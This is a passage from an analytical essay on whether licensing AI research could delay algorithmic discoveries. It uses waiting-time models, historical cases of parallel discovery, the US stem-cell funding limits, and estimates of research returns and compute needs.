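A 10% yearly chance of rediscovery implies an average wait of about ten years. That matters little to science in the long run, but it is a long time for AI policy, as long as the whole delay that governments achieve in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Clancy calculates the effect of removing only one researcher. If a licence also stopped half of the others, the yearly chance would fall to about 5%, and the idea would have a 36% chance of remaining unfound after 20 years. If it stopped nine-tenths of them,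 the chance of the idea remaining unfound for that long would be 82%.

Clancy mentions two weaknesses in the calculation, which are that the yearly chance may not be constant and that it surely differs between ideas. In the protein archive, the busiest group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an idea with a 2% yearly chance attracted 50 times as many searchers, the average wait would fall from fifty years to about one. That comparison is rough, because many of the submissions concern proteins whose structures other teams have already solved. But the methods that AI companies compete hardest to find may well resemble the busiest proteins more than the median ones.

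### Waiting for cheaper chips

The formula assumes that a group could find the idea at any time, but many ideas become possible only after another advance. A training method might be useless, or impossible to test, until chips are cheap enough. A research licence reduces the number of investigators, one of Merton's two conditions for inevitability, but it does not delay the necessary tools if the missing tool is a chip that companies can still legally make.

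Suppose a government introduces a licence in 2027 and the chips needed for a certain method arrive at the start of 2030. Without the licence, the ten groups in the worked example would find the method about five months after the chips arrive. If the licence reduced the number to five, they would take about eleven months. The public would have waited roughly three years for the chips in either case, so the licence accounts for only the last five months or so of the wait. That short delay favours the critics. The shared wait for chips also explains why multiples cluster, because all the groups began their real search at the same moment.

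A prerequisite can also arrive gradually. Cheaper chips let each group run more experiments, which might raise its chance of success every year. If every group's rate of discovery doubles annually, halving the number of groups delays the discovery by at most one year, because the remaining half always works at the rate the whole field would have reached a year earlier. Cutting the number to a tenth delays the discovery by at most 3.3 years, and cutting it to a hundredth by at most 6.6 years. With a constant rate, a cut to a hundredth would have delayed the discovery in the worked example by 45 years.

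This is the best mathematical reason to doubt the longest delays in the table, though nobody has shown that discovery rates in AI double every year. The conclusion also depends on why the rate rises. If cheap chips are responsible, chip limits like those MIRI proposes would slow the rise. If the cause is a growing stock of published ideas, a licence that reduced publication would also slow it. Clancy points out that rates may fall instead, because a field can move further away from a discovery it missed.

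### Chains of ideas

Few important systems depend on a single idea. If a capability requires five ideas, and nobody can work on each one until somebody has found the one before it, the delays add up. If each idea is as hard to find as the one in the worked example, ten groups would find all five in 2.25 years on average, five groups in 4.5 years, and a single group in more than 22 years.

Chains also help the case for licensing because one lucky discovery is no longer enough to defeat the law. A single remaining group has a 67% chance of finding one such idea within five years, but less than a 1% chance of finding all five. The delay to the finished system can therefore be long and fairly dependable even if the delay per idea is short.

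But not every delay in a chain matters. If an idea would have arrived three years before the chips needed to use it, a licence could hold it back by two years without affecting the final date. There may also be several routes to the same capability. If the remaining groups can pursue two equally promising routes without extra resources, the combined rate of success is double that of one route. The delays add up only along a sequence of steps that nobody can skip or replace, and outsiders will seldom know in advance which steps those are.

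### Unequal groups, similar groups and newcomers

The worked example assumed ten equally good groups. If one leading group instead does half of the effective searching and nine smaller groups share the rest, stopping the nine adds only 0.45 years, compared with about four years when all the groups were equal. Stopping only the leader also adds 0.45 years, compared with 18 days for stopping one of ten equal groups. Unequal ability therefore strengthens the critics' case if the leader is abroad or ignores the law, and the defenders' case if the leader is a company that the regulator can easily reach.

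The formula also assumes that the groups search independently. Researchers who had similar training and read the same papers tend to try similar things. In the extreme case, ten groups would work through the same list of experiments in the same order and at the same speed. All ten would find the idea on the same day, so stopping nine of them would not delay the discovery. The historical record would show ten groups making the same discovery, just as it would if ten independent groups had each been very likely to succeed.

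Real groups are somewhere in between. Similarity among them strengthens the critics' case for ideas on the common path but weakens it for other ideas. Ten groups that all ignore an unfashionable approach add nothing to the chance of finding it, so the discovery may depend on one or two eccentrics. If a licence requirement stopped them, the delay could be very long, even in a field with hundreds of laboratories.

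People also respond to the licence. In a race where the first finder takes most of the credit or profit, each competitor who leaves improves the odds for everyone else. Suppose that a licence stops eight of the ten groups, which on its own would add 1.8 years. If the improved odds attract three new groups of equal ability from outside the law's reach, five groups are then searching and the delay falls to 0.45 years. The groups that were already outside might also move from obscure problems to the valuable ones that their rivals have abandoned, which would make *s* higher for the most valuable ideas than for the field as a whole.

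Both responses favour the critics, but they have limits. New groups need time to learn the field and raise money, and the delay continues in the meantime. They also need a reason to enter. A licensing requirement in one country would still leave them a large commercial reward, but a worldwide ban on using the method would remove most of it.

### When the delay is too short to matter

Whether licensing is futile depends on how much delay a government wants. If it wants at least *D* years, the formula for a constant rate gives the largest share of the search that it can allow to continue:

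s = W / (W + D)

Suppose that a delay of less than a year is not worth the trouble. For an idea that ten groups would otherwise find in 0.45 years, *s* must be below 0.31, so the licence has to remove more than two-thirds of the effective search worldwide. For an idea that the field would otherwise find in a month, it has to remove more than 92%. A country that hosts half of the world's search could not achieve either reduction by stopping only its own researchers, so the critics would be right that licensing is futile for both ideas.

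For the chain of five ideas, the licence needs to remove only about 31% of the search. For a single idea with an average wait of ten years, removing a tenth of it is enough.

Even where these thresholds are met, the critics can be right if the groups' searches advance almost together, if newcomers quickly replace those who leave, or if everyone is mainly waiting for chips. Their argument fails when the ordinary wait is long, when many steps must be done in sequence, or when the licence covers nearly all of the capable searchers.

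## Parallel discovery of algorithms in AI

The delay a licence gains depends on how long the remaining groups would take to find an idea without help. Several famous AI methods appeared in more than one place within days or months, but these gaps may understate that time because the later groups often had help. Some had read the first group's paper, and others had seen its product and knew that the method worked.

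An independent find is a discovery made by a group that doesn't know anyone else has made it. Rediscovery after a hint means finding a method while knowing that someone has made it work, but not how. Adoption means using a method that its discoverers have published. Only independent finds directly show how soon others would succeed if licensing stopped the leading group, because that group would then have no discovery to publish or hint at.

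### Independent finds

Backpropagation, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks, calculates how much each adjustable number in a network contributed to an error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described the underlying calculation in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos proposed using it to train models in his 1974 Harvard thesis and published an application to neural networks in 1982. David Parker described the method in a 1982 invention report at Stanford and a 1985 technical report at MIT. Yann LeCun published a closely related procedure, in French, in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams circulated their version in September 1985, and their 1986 paper in *Nature* made the method popular.

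Both sides can cite the history of backpropagation. If a law had stopped Rumelhart's group, Parker and LeCun would still have had the method, so the law would have achieved little. But in the 11 years between Werbos's thesis and the discoveries of 1985, hardly anyone trained neural networks this way. The mathematics was available, but few people were looking for it, and those who found it early did not persuade others to use it.

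The variational autoencoder is a clearer case. This network learns to compress data into a few random variables and to generate new examples from them. Backpropagation cannot pass through a random draw, so the method draws noise ε from a fixed distribution and calculates the variable as z = μ + σε, where the network learns μ and σ. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, posted their paper on 20 December 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra, at DeepMind, posted the same idea 27 days later. Kingma and Welling acknowledged in a revision of their paper that the DeepMind group had worked independently.

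An even closer case came in February 2025. Language models use attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Sparse attention reduces this by comparing each word with only part of the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek posted *Native Sparse Attention* on 16 February, and its rival Moonshot AI posted *MoBA* on 18 February. Both methods divide the text into blocks, score the blocks for relevance and attend only to the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek's method learns a compressed summary of each block and always includes the most recent words, while Moonshot's scores each block using a simple average.

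Two days is too short for either company to have copied the other, since DeepSeek had trained a 27-billion-parameter model with its method and Moonshot was already using its own in a product. But both wanted to process long documents with less computation and were building on years of published work on sparse attention. They resemble the groups in the earlier calculation that work through the same list of experiments. Stopping one of them would have delayed the idea very little, but we can't infer the same for ideas that were not on the list.

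These cases are famous partly because researchers made the same discovery independently at about the same time. Nobody has counted how many AI methods had only one discoverer, so these cases, like Merton's collection, can't show what share of discoveries are made in parallel.

### Reasoning models and the value of a hint

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explained that OpenAI had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Its charts showed that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily with more of this training and more time to think. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems and the earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI also published several complete chains of reasoning,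 in which the model tried an approach, noticed a mistake and started again.

The company withheld the training algorithm, the data and its method for assigning rewards. It also hid the raw reasoning from the product's users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November, 69 days after o1. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, and described its training. Moonshot announced Kimi k1.5 the same day, with a technical report. Both companies reported scores close to o1's on the mathematics competition, about four months after OpenAI's announcement.

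The followers had to work out for themselves what to reward and how. Many outsiders guessed that o1 relied on a second model that graded each step of the reasoning, which OpenAI had written about in 2023, or on a search through a tree of partial solutions. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither had worked well. Moonshot got its results without either. Both companies found that rewarding correct final answers on a large scale was enough. In one experiment, DeepSeek started from a model with no special training in reasoning and used simple rules to check its answers. The model's score on the competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its chains of reasoning grew longer without any instruction to write more.

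DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have found this recipe independently of each other, and they used different algorithms. DeepSeek's algorithm, which compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same question, dates from February 2024, seven months before o1. The critics can fairly say that much of the necessary knowledge was already public or known to the followers.

But neither company was independent of OpenAI. DeepSeek's paper credits o1 with being the first to improve results by lengthening the chain of reasoning, and says that how to do this was still an open question. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, wrote afterwards that the company had seen long chains of reasoning help small models with arithmetic more than a year earlier, but had worked on longer inputs instead, mainly because long chains were expensive to run. Moonshot evidently had part of the idea but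 no reason to think it was worth the money until o1 came out.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so deliberately, but that web pages in its training data contained some OpenAI outputs. These could have improved DeepSeek's starting model, but they would not have revealed OpenAI's training method.

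The four months therefore measure how long rediscovery took after a hint, and it could have taken much longer without one. Suppose, for illustration, that knowing the method worked made each company ten times as likely to find it in any given month. A four-month wait with the hint would then correspond to more than three years without it. The companies may also have had a hint before September, because Reuters reported in July that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry.

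DeepSeek's method spread even faster once it was published. Within four days, a group at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect on a number puzzle for about $30.

Some rivals may have needed longer than four months to get the full benefit. In a late-2026 addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2024) compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. The rate at its competitor Anthropic also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both accelerations, about a year apart. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems that help with its research. If nostalgebraist is right, a well-funded company needed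 about a year to exploit an idea that it knew to be valuable.

### One group published the transformer and others adopted it

Eight researchers working with Google posted *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, on 12 June 2017. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in June 2018, and Google used it for BERT that October. Nobody else is known to have invented it independently. Others may have been close to the same design and stopped when the paper appeared, which would make the transformer one of Merton's cut-short multiples, but its quick spread is not evidence of that.

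The transformer had partial substitutes. Earlier translation systems read a sentence one word at a time, so they couldn't take full advantage of modern chips, which do many calculations at once. Five weeks before Google's transformer paper, Facebook's researchers posted a model that removed this restriction in a different way. Google's smaller transformer translated English into German better than Facebook's model and took about a third as much compute to train. Without the transformer, the field would still have had some of the transformer's advantage over older designs.

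Researchers have since built other alternatives, such as RWKV and Mamba, that come close to matching transformers of similar size. Both appeared in 2023, about six years after the transformer. Their inventors could learn from the transformer but had less reason to hurry because a good design was already available, so this gap is a poor estimate of how long the field would have taken to find a comparable design without the transformer.

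### A few changes account for most of the gains

The effect of delaying one idea depends on how much progress comes from it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which changes had made language models more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues had estimated the total improvement at 22,000-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and changed one component at a time. Most changes saved little compute, and none of the refinements made to the transformer after 2017 reduced it by as much as a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

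They then trained transformers at a range of sizes, along with LSTMs, which were the leading design before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extrapolated a 352-fold saving from switching to an early transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At the smaller budgets of 2017, the saving was about 77-fold.

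One other change, in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data, also mattered more at larger scales. OpenAI published advice on this in 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022, in work known as Chinchilla, by recommending more data. Gundlach and colleagues put the saving from this correction at 3.7-fold. Everything else they examined besides the transformer saved 2.6-fold, and the total including the transformer was about 3,360-fold. Because savings multiply, they compared logarithms, and by that measure the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together accounted for 88% of the total.

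These figures allow a rough estimate of how far missing one idea would have set the field back. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold increase takes a little over four years, so a field that still had only LSTMs in 2023 would have got about as much from its chips as early transformers could have delivered with the compute budgets of 2019. Missing only the Chinchilla correction would have set the field back about 11 months, and missing a typical refinement worth less than 1.5-fold would have set it back less than four months. The loss from missing the transformer might have been greater than this estimate, since investors might not have paid for so many chips without its success.

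If future progress is equally concentrated, a licence that delays one large idea could achieve more than one that delays dozens of small ones. Many groups' ability to produce small refinements would also matter little. But large ideas are not always hard to rediscover. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning models were worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, and DeepSeek and Moonshot found the method behind them within months of a hint.

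Regulators would also struggle to tell which ideas had large benefits. Ideas whose benefits grow with scale can look modest in small experiments, and some might even make small models worse. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute would therefore make such ideas harder to discover as well as to use, an effect of chip controls on research that the usual estimates leave out.

Old discoveries also continue to produce efficiency gains as training budgets grow. If a company trains the same kind of transformer every year with a growing budget, its algorithms appear to become about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, even though nobody has discovered anything new. A licence introduced after an important method is public cannot take away these gains, so forecasts that count them as new discoveries overstate how much progress licensing could prevent.

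The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the largest models of 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% either way, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gains. But better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, and their total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues'.

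Some of the missing factor may be better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published training recipe with each year's public text dataset, from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold and newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. Their experiments were also small and covered only years after the transformer was introduced. But if the result holds at larger scales, a licence that covered learning methods but not the selection and cleaning of data would have missed most of the recent progress in pretraining.

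### Do rival companies make the same gains separately?

The leading companies no longer publish most of their methods, so outsiders rarely learn whether rivals have found the same ones. Two disclosures in late 2026 provided some indirect evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Twelve days later, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replied with the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models. Pachocki and Kaplan are the chief scientists of their companies, and both want a shared measure that could help companies slow down.

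Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it does so. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word or piece of a word that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22.

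OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is seven times as fast. These figures come from *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Anthropic's loss also fell in 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 and 0.279 in February 2025. The loss then fell from 0.250 in April 2026 to 0.237 for the best released model in November, and to 0.225 for an unreleased one. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) notes that each company tests its models on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

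Anthropic and OpenAI both made progress in the same year, but their curves do not show the same sudden advance. Anthropic's figures imply a decline of about 0.018 a year in the early period. Between April and November 2026, the rate was about 0.022 a year for released models, or 0.043 if the unreleased model is included. Anthropic's rate therefore increased by a factor of between 1 and 2.5, and OpenAI's by a factor of 7.

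Even if the curves matched, the cause would be unclear. Raschka wants to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, because a company can lower its loss with more chips as well as with better methods. Methods probably mattered a great deal at Anthropic. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Kaplan considers algorithmic progress the main source of recent gains in capability.

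OpenAI may simply have been catching up. In a pseudonymous comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) argues that the company failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the sharp bend in early 2026 marks the end of a delay at one company, and there was no burst of discovery for its rivals to match.

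The measurements are open to doubt too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, which would alter the average. OpenAI also tested its models on only a small amount of text. Even so, Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artefact.

A larger problem is that pretraining loss does not capture the reasoning methods that rivals are known to have rediscovered. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds that among downloadable models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose about half as fast as at the frontier of such models. Loss curves may therefore leave out about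 half the progress, although Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies.

The disclosures are consistent with rival companies making useful gains separately, but they cannot show whether the companies found the same methods, found different methods that worked equally well, or learned from each other through departing staff and published papers.

AI companies act as if their rivals lack some of what they know. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions would be pointless if other developers already knew all of this information. Pachocki likewise hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they would give competitors a clearer picture of the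 company's position. Competitors can infer from a loss figure that a better method exists, even if they can't tell how it works.

### Would somebody have found it already?

Somebody eventually found all of these methods. Byrnes expects a much more powerful kind of algorithm, closer to what the brain does, that nobody has found yet. A common objection is that somebody would have found such an algorithm by now if it existed, because it would make so much money. Both this objection and the futility argument rely on the premise that people find valuable ideas soon after it becomes possible to do so.

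Byrnes replies with examples of inventions that seem to have arrived late. Travellers carried heavy suitcases for decades before Bernard Sadow applied for a US patent on wheeled luggage in 1970, although wheels were not new. Bitcoin appeared in 2008 but combined techniques that mostly dated from the 1990s or earlier. The "torpedo" baseball bat, which has more of its wood where players usually hit the ball, became popular only in 2025, in a sport where a small advantage is worth millions of dollars. Byrnes also includes nuclear chain reactions, but with less confidence.

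Most of these are weak comparisons with AI. Few people were working full time on better luggage, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to improve AI. But most of them work on language models. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years, partly because the excitement over language models drew attention away from everything else. If so, few people may be looking for a different kind of algorithm, even though the field is huge.

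Byrnes's main evidence is still the human cortex, which neuroscientists have failed to explain despite decades of effort and billions of dollars. Critics dispute how much this proves, since brains may be more complicated than Byrnes thinks, or language models may already use much of the same algorithm. An incomplete version of a better method might also be useful enough to attract attention and money, in which case many groups would be working on it before anyone completed it.

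The algorithm may also have been impossible to test until recently. A human brain does roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, by one estimate. Renting that much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and may cost about $30,000 by 2030. If researchers need many experiments on that scale, they are only now able to afford them, and the idea is not overdue. Byrnes can't easily accept this explanation, because he guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough.

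In 2025 he also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that nobody had proved despite a million-dollar prize. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported. The problem had been open for 167 years, so fame and money do not guarantee a quick solution. But it was solved soon after a powerful new tool became available, as critics of licensing would expect.

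If a simple and valuable idea has been within reach for decades and nobody has found it, researchers do not reliably find ideas as soon as they can. Suppose people could have found such an idea at any time in the past 20 years but did not. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance that somebody finds it next year at about 1 in 22. At that constant rate, the average wait would be 22 years, and stopping half of the effective search would add another 22. The estimate is crude, and the wait would be shorter if the number of searchers were growing or a new tool had made the search easier.

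Critics of licensing therefore gain little by objecting that somebody would already have found this kind of algorithm. If the algorithm does not exist, licensing has nothing to delay. If it exists and researchers have overlooked it for decades, there is no reason to assume that a second group would find it within a few months of the first.

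## How far a licence would shrink the pool of researchers

The delay from a licence depends on *s*, the research effort that remains under it. Nobody has measured *s* for AI, so any estimate has to start from rough counts of researchers and from other fields where governments have restricted research.

### How many people could do the work

Scher thinks that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. In 2025 Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. They also report a common belief that only a few hundred people are critical to progress. The staff figure is probably out of date, since the total staff of frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham,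 Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

A small pool makes a licence easier to enforce, since most of these people work for a few well-known companies. It also means a few exceptions can matter a great deal. If 500 people were critical and one government secretly kept 50 of them at work, *s* could be close to 0.1 even if everyone else obeyed the law.

Scher guesses that a worldwide prohibition would cut effort to 1–10% of its former level. He reasons that most companies and individuals obey laws, partly because they fear punishment, which in this case might include prison. He also expects investors to withdraw money from legally risky work, and researchers who continue to face social stigma. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the law. He cites research on deterrence in general, but no case in which a prohibition cut a field of research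 this far.

The waiting-time formula gives a delay 11 times as long at 1% as at 10%.

These reasons apply best to companies. Scher also considers secret government projects and rogue academics, neither of which depends on private investors. A government that wanted the research could pay for it and protect its researchers from prosecution, so the low end of the guess is plausible only if every major government complies.

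Governments could also pay researchers to do something else. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear weapons.

### Licences with gaps

Scher's guess concerns a worldwide prohibition. A licence might apply in only one country, or regulators might grant it to almost everyone who applied. If the law covers a share *c* of the world's effective research, and a share *k* of the covered research continues, either legally or illegally, then

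s = 1 − c × (1 − k)

The table shows the remaining effort in nine cases.

| Covered research that continues | Law covers half the world's research | Law covers 90% | Law covers all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A country that hosts half of the world's research cannot bring *s* below 0.5, however strictly it enforces the law. If nine-tenths of researchers obtained a worldwide licence, *s* would be 0.9, and most ideas would be delayed hardly at all. On these numbers, the critics are right about permissive licences and most national ones.

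But a permissive regulator could still be strict about particular ideas. Suppose it approved 90% of all projects but refused every project on one dangerous method. Overall *s* would be 0.9, while *s* for that method might be 0.1. The regulator could be this selective only if it could recognise the method in a research plan.

The formula also assumes that the amount of research the law doesn't cover stays the same. But researchers may emigrate or find foreign partners, and foreign laboratories may expand to fill the gap.

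### The American limits on stem-cell funding

A US policy announced in August 2001 partly tested these responses. President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body, to existing lines. A line is a stock of cells that a laboratory keeps growing from a single source. Research on new lines remained legal, but scientists had to pay for it with private, state or local money and keep it physically separate from their federally funded work.

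*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated the new policy's effect by comparing human embryonic stem cell research with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. American scientists had pioneered both in 1998, and the policy did not apply to RNA interference. Furman and colleagues counted how many later papers each year cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells and 51 on RNA interference. They looked for a fall in American citing papers relative to foreign ones that occurred only in the stem-cell field.

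The study found that American research building on the stem-cell papers was 59% below the expected level in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. The shortfall over the whole period was 35–40%, but the gap in 2007 was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. The leading universities could raise private money more easily. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donor support by 2006. Americans with foreign partners also fell behind less than those without them. State governments also contributed money, but little of it had arrived when the recovery began.

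Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), by contrast, used a broader count in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* and concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. American authors contributed to 34% of these, about the same share as for papers on RNA interference and slightly more than for papers on other stem cells.

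The two findings can be reconciled. Vakili and colleagues also found that American research lagged at first and then caught up. The field produced only 42 papers in the five years after the first major study in 1998, so a shortfall in 2002 and 2003 hardly affects a total that runs to 2010. The early shortfall is more relevant than the total to someone who wants to delay research by two or three years.

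Even that 59% shortfall in American work would have cut the world's output by only about a fifth, because American authors contributed to about a third of the papers in the comparison field. Foreign scientists may have made up some of the difference. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine described American reluctance as an opportunity for their own countries. Any resulting increase in foreign work would also make the American shortfall look larger than it was, because Furman and colleagues measured it against foreign output.

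Stricter laws had a stronger and more lasting effect. Vakili and colleagues identified ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, that constrained embryonic stem-cell research, typically by making it illegal. Scientists there contributed 11% of the papers in that field, compared with 28% of papers on other stem cells and 25% on RNA interference. If their share would otherwise have been similar in all three fields, these countries produced about 40% of the embryonic stem-cell research they would have without the constraints. Countries with flexible rules contributed 54% of the embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 37–43% of the papers in the other two fields.

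The 40% figure is well above Scher's 1–10%, but the constraints were only partial. Germany, for example, allowed work on existing lines. Some of the gap may also reflect scientists' own moral objections, which would have kept them out of the field even without a law.

The comparison with AI is imperfect in other ways. The American policy did not restrict privately funded research, whereas a research licence would apply regardless of who funded the work. Frontier AI companies also need far more money than a stem-cell laboratory, so they would find it harder to replace investors who left. On the other hand, AI researchers could make far more money than stem-cell scientists by continuing, and they would not need a supply of embryos. The stem-cell experience does show that researchers adapt within a few years, starting with the best funded and best connected, so a licence that looked effective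 at first could be much less effective by its fifth year.

### Progress falls by less than effort

Some researchers duplicate each other's work, so losing half of them may cost a field less than half of its progress. Economists allow for this with an exponent. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives a standard equation for the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

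Here *A* is the efficiency already achieved, *E* is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly progress becomes harder as *A* rises. The exponent λ describes how much a field gains from more people working at the same time. Halving effort halves the rate of progress if λ is 1, but leaves 0.5^0.5, or 71%, of the former rate if λ is 0.5.

The table shows how much of the former rate of progress would remain immediately after a licence took effect.

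| Remaining effort | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 10% |

These percentages should replace *s* in the waiting-time formula if diminishing returns apply to the search for a single idea. In the worked example with ten equal groups, cutting effort to a tenth delayed the discovery by about four years. If λ is 0.5, the delay is only about one year. Diminishing returns therefore strengthen the critics' case considerably, though cutting effort to a hundredth would still delay the discovery by about four years with λ at 0.5.

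Nobody has a good estimate of λ for AI. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 but notes that this is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The same problem affects estimates for AI software. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares published estimates of the return to software research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The central estimates range from about 0.8 to 4. Cunningham and colleagues use a return of about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year.

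In the simplest version of the model, this return is λ divided by β. A return of 1 could mean that both are 1 or both are 0.5. The historical data would look the same in either case, but halving the number of researchers would initially cut progress by 50% in the first case and 29% in the second. A regulator therefore cannot work out from the published estimates how much a licence would slow research.

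Economists' estimates of the return to research effort may also be wrong. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the data come from years in which compute grew rapidly. Some of the progress that economists credit to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make research effort look more productive than it was. It is also unclear whom to count as an AI researcher, since people in neighbouring fields contribute ideas.

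These returns may also not hold under a licence, because economists have estimated them in growing fields and a licence might remove nine-tenths of a field within a year. If the people who left included the only experts in some necessary skill, progress could fall by much more than the estimates in the table.

Growth in the remaining effort can matter more than λ. Tadepalli's sources suggest that staff numbers at frontier companies have grown about 2.3-fold a year. If the remaining effort kept growing at that rate, the delay would be limited to a little under three years after a cut to a tenth and about five and a half years after a cut to a hundredth, whatever the value of λ, for the same reason as in the earlier example of annual doubling. But this growth depended on investors who expected large profits, and a worldwide prohibition would drive most of them away.

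### What researchers could do with a few chips

A licence is hardest to enforce against people who need little equipment. The best evidence on how many discoveries such people could make comes from Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. Barnett found that eight H100 chips were enough for about half of the innovations behind two large language models. He listed 36 pretraining innovations and added up the computation in the experiments that each original paper reported.

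The transformer was among the innovations that needed less computation. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips of an older type, and their published experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that much computation in about an hour and a half at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible computation, many because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without a full training run. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. The work on ZeRO, a way of dividing the training of a model among many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

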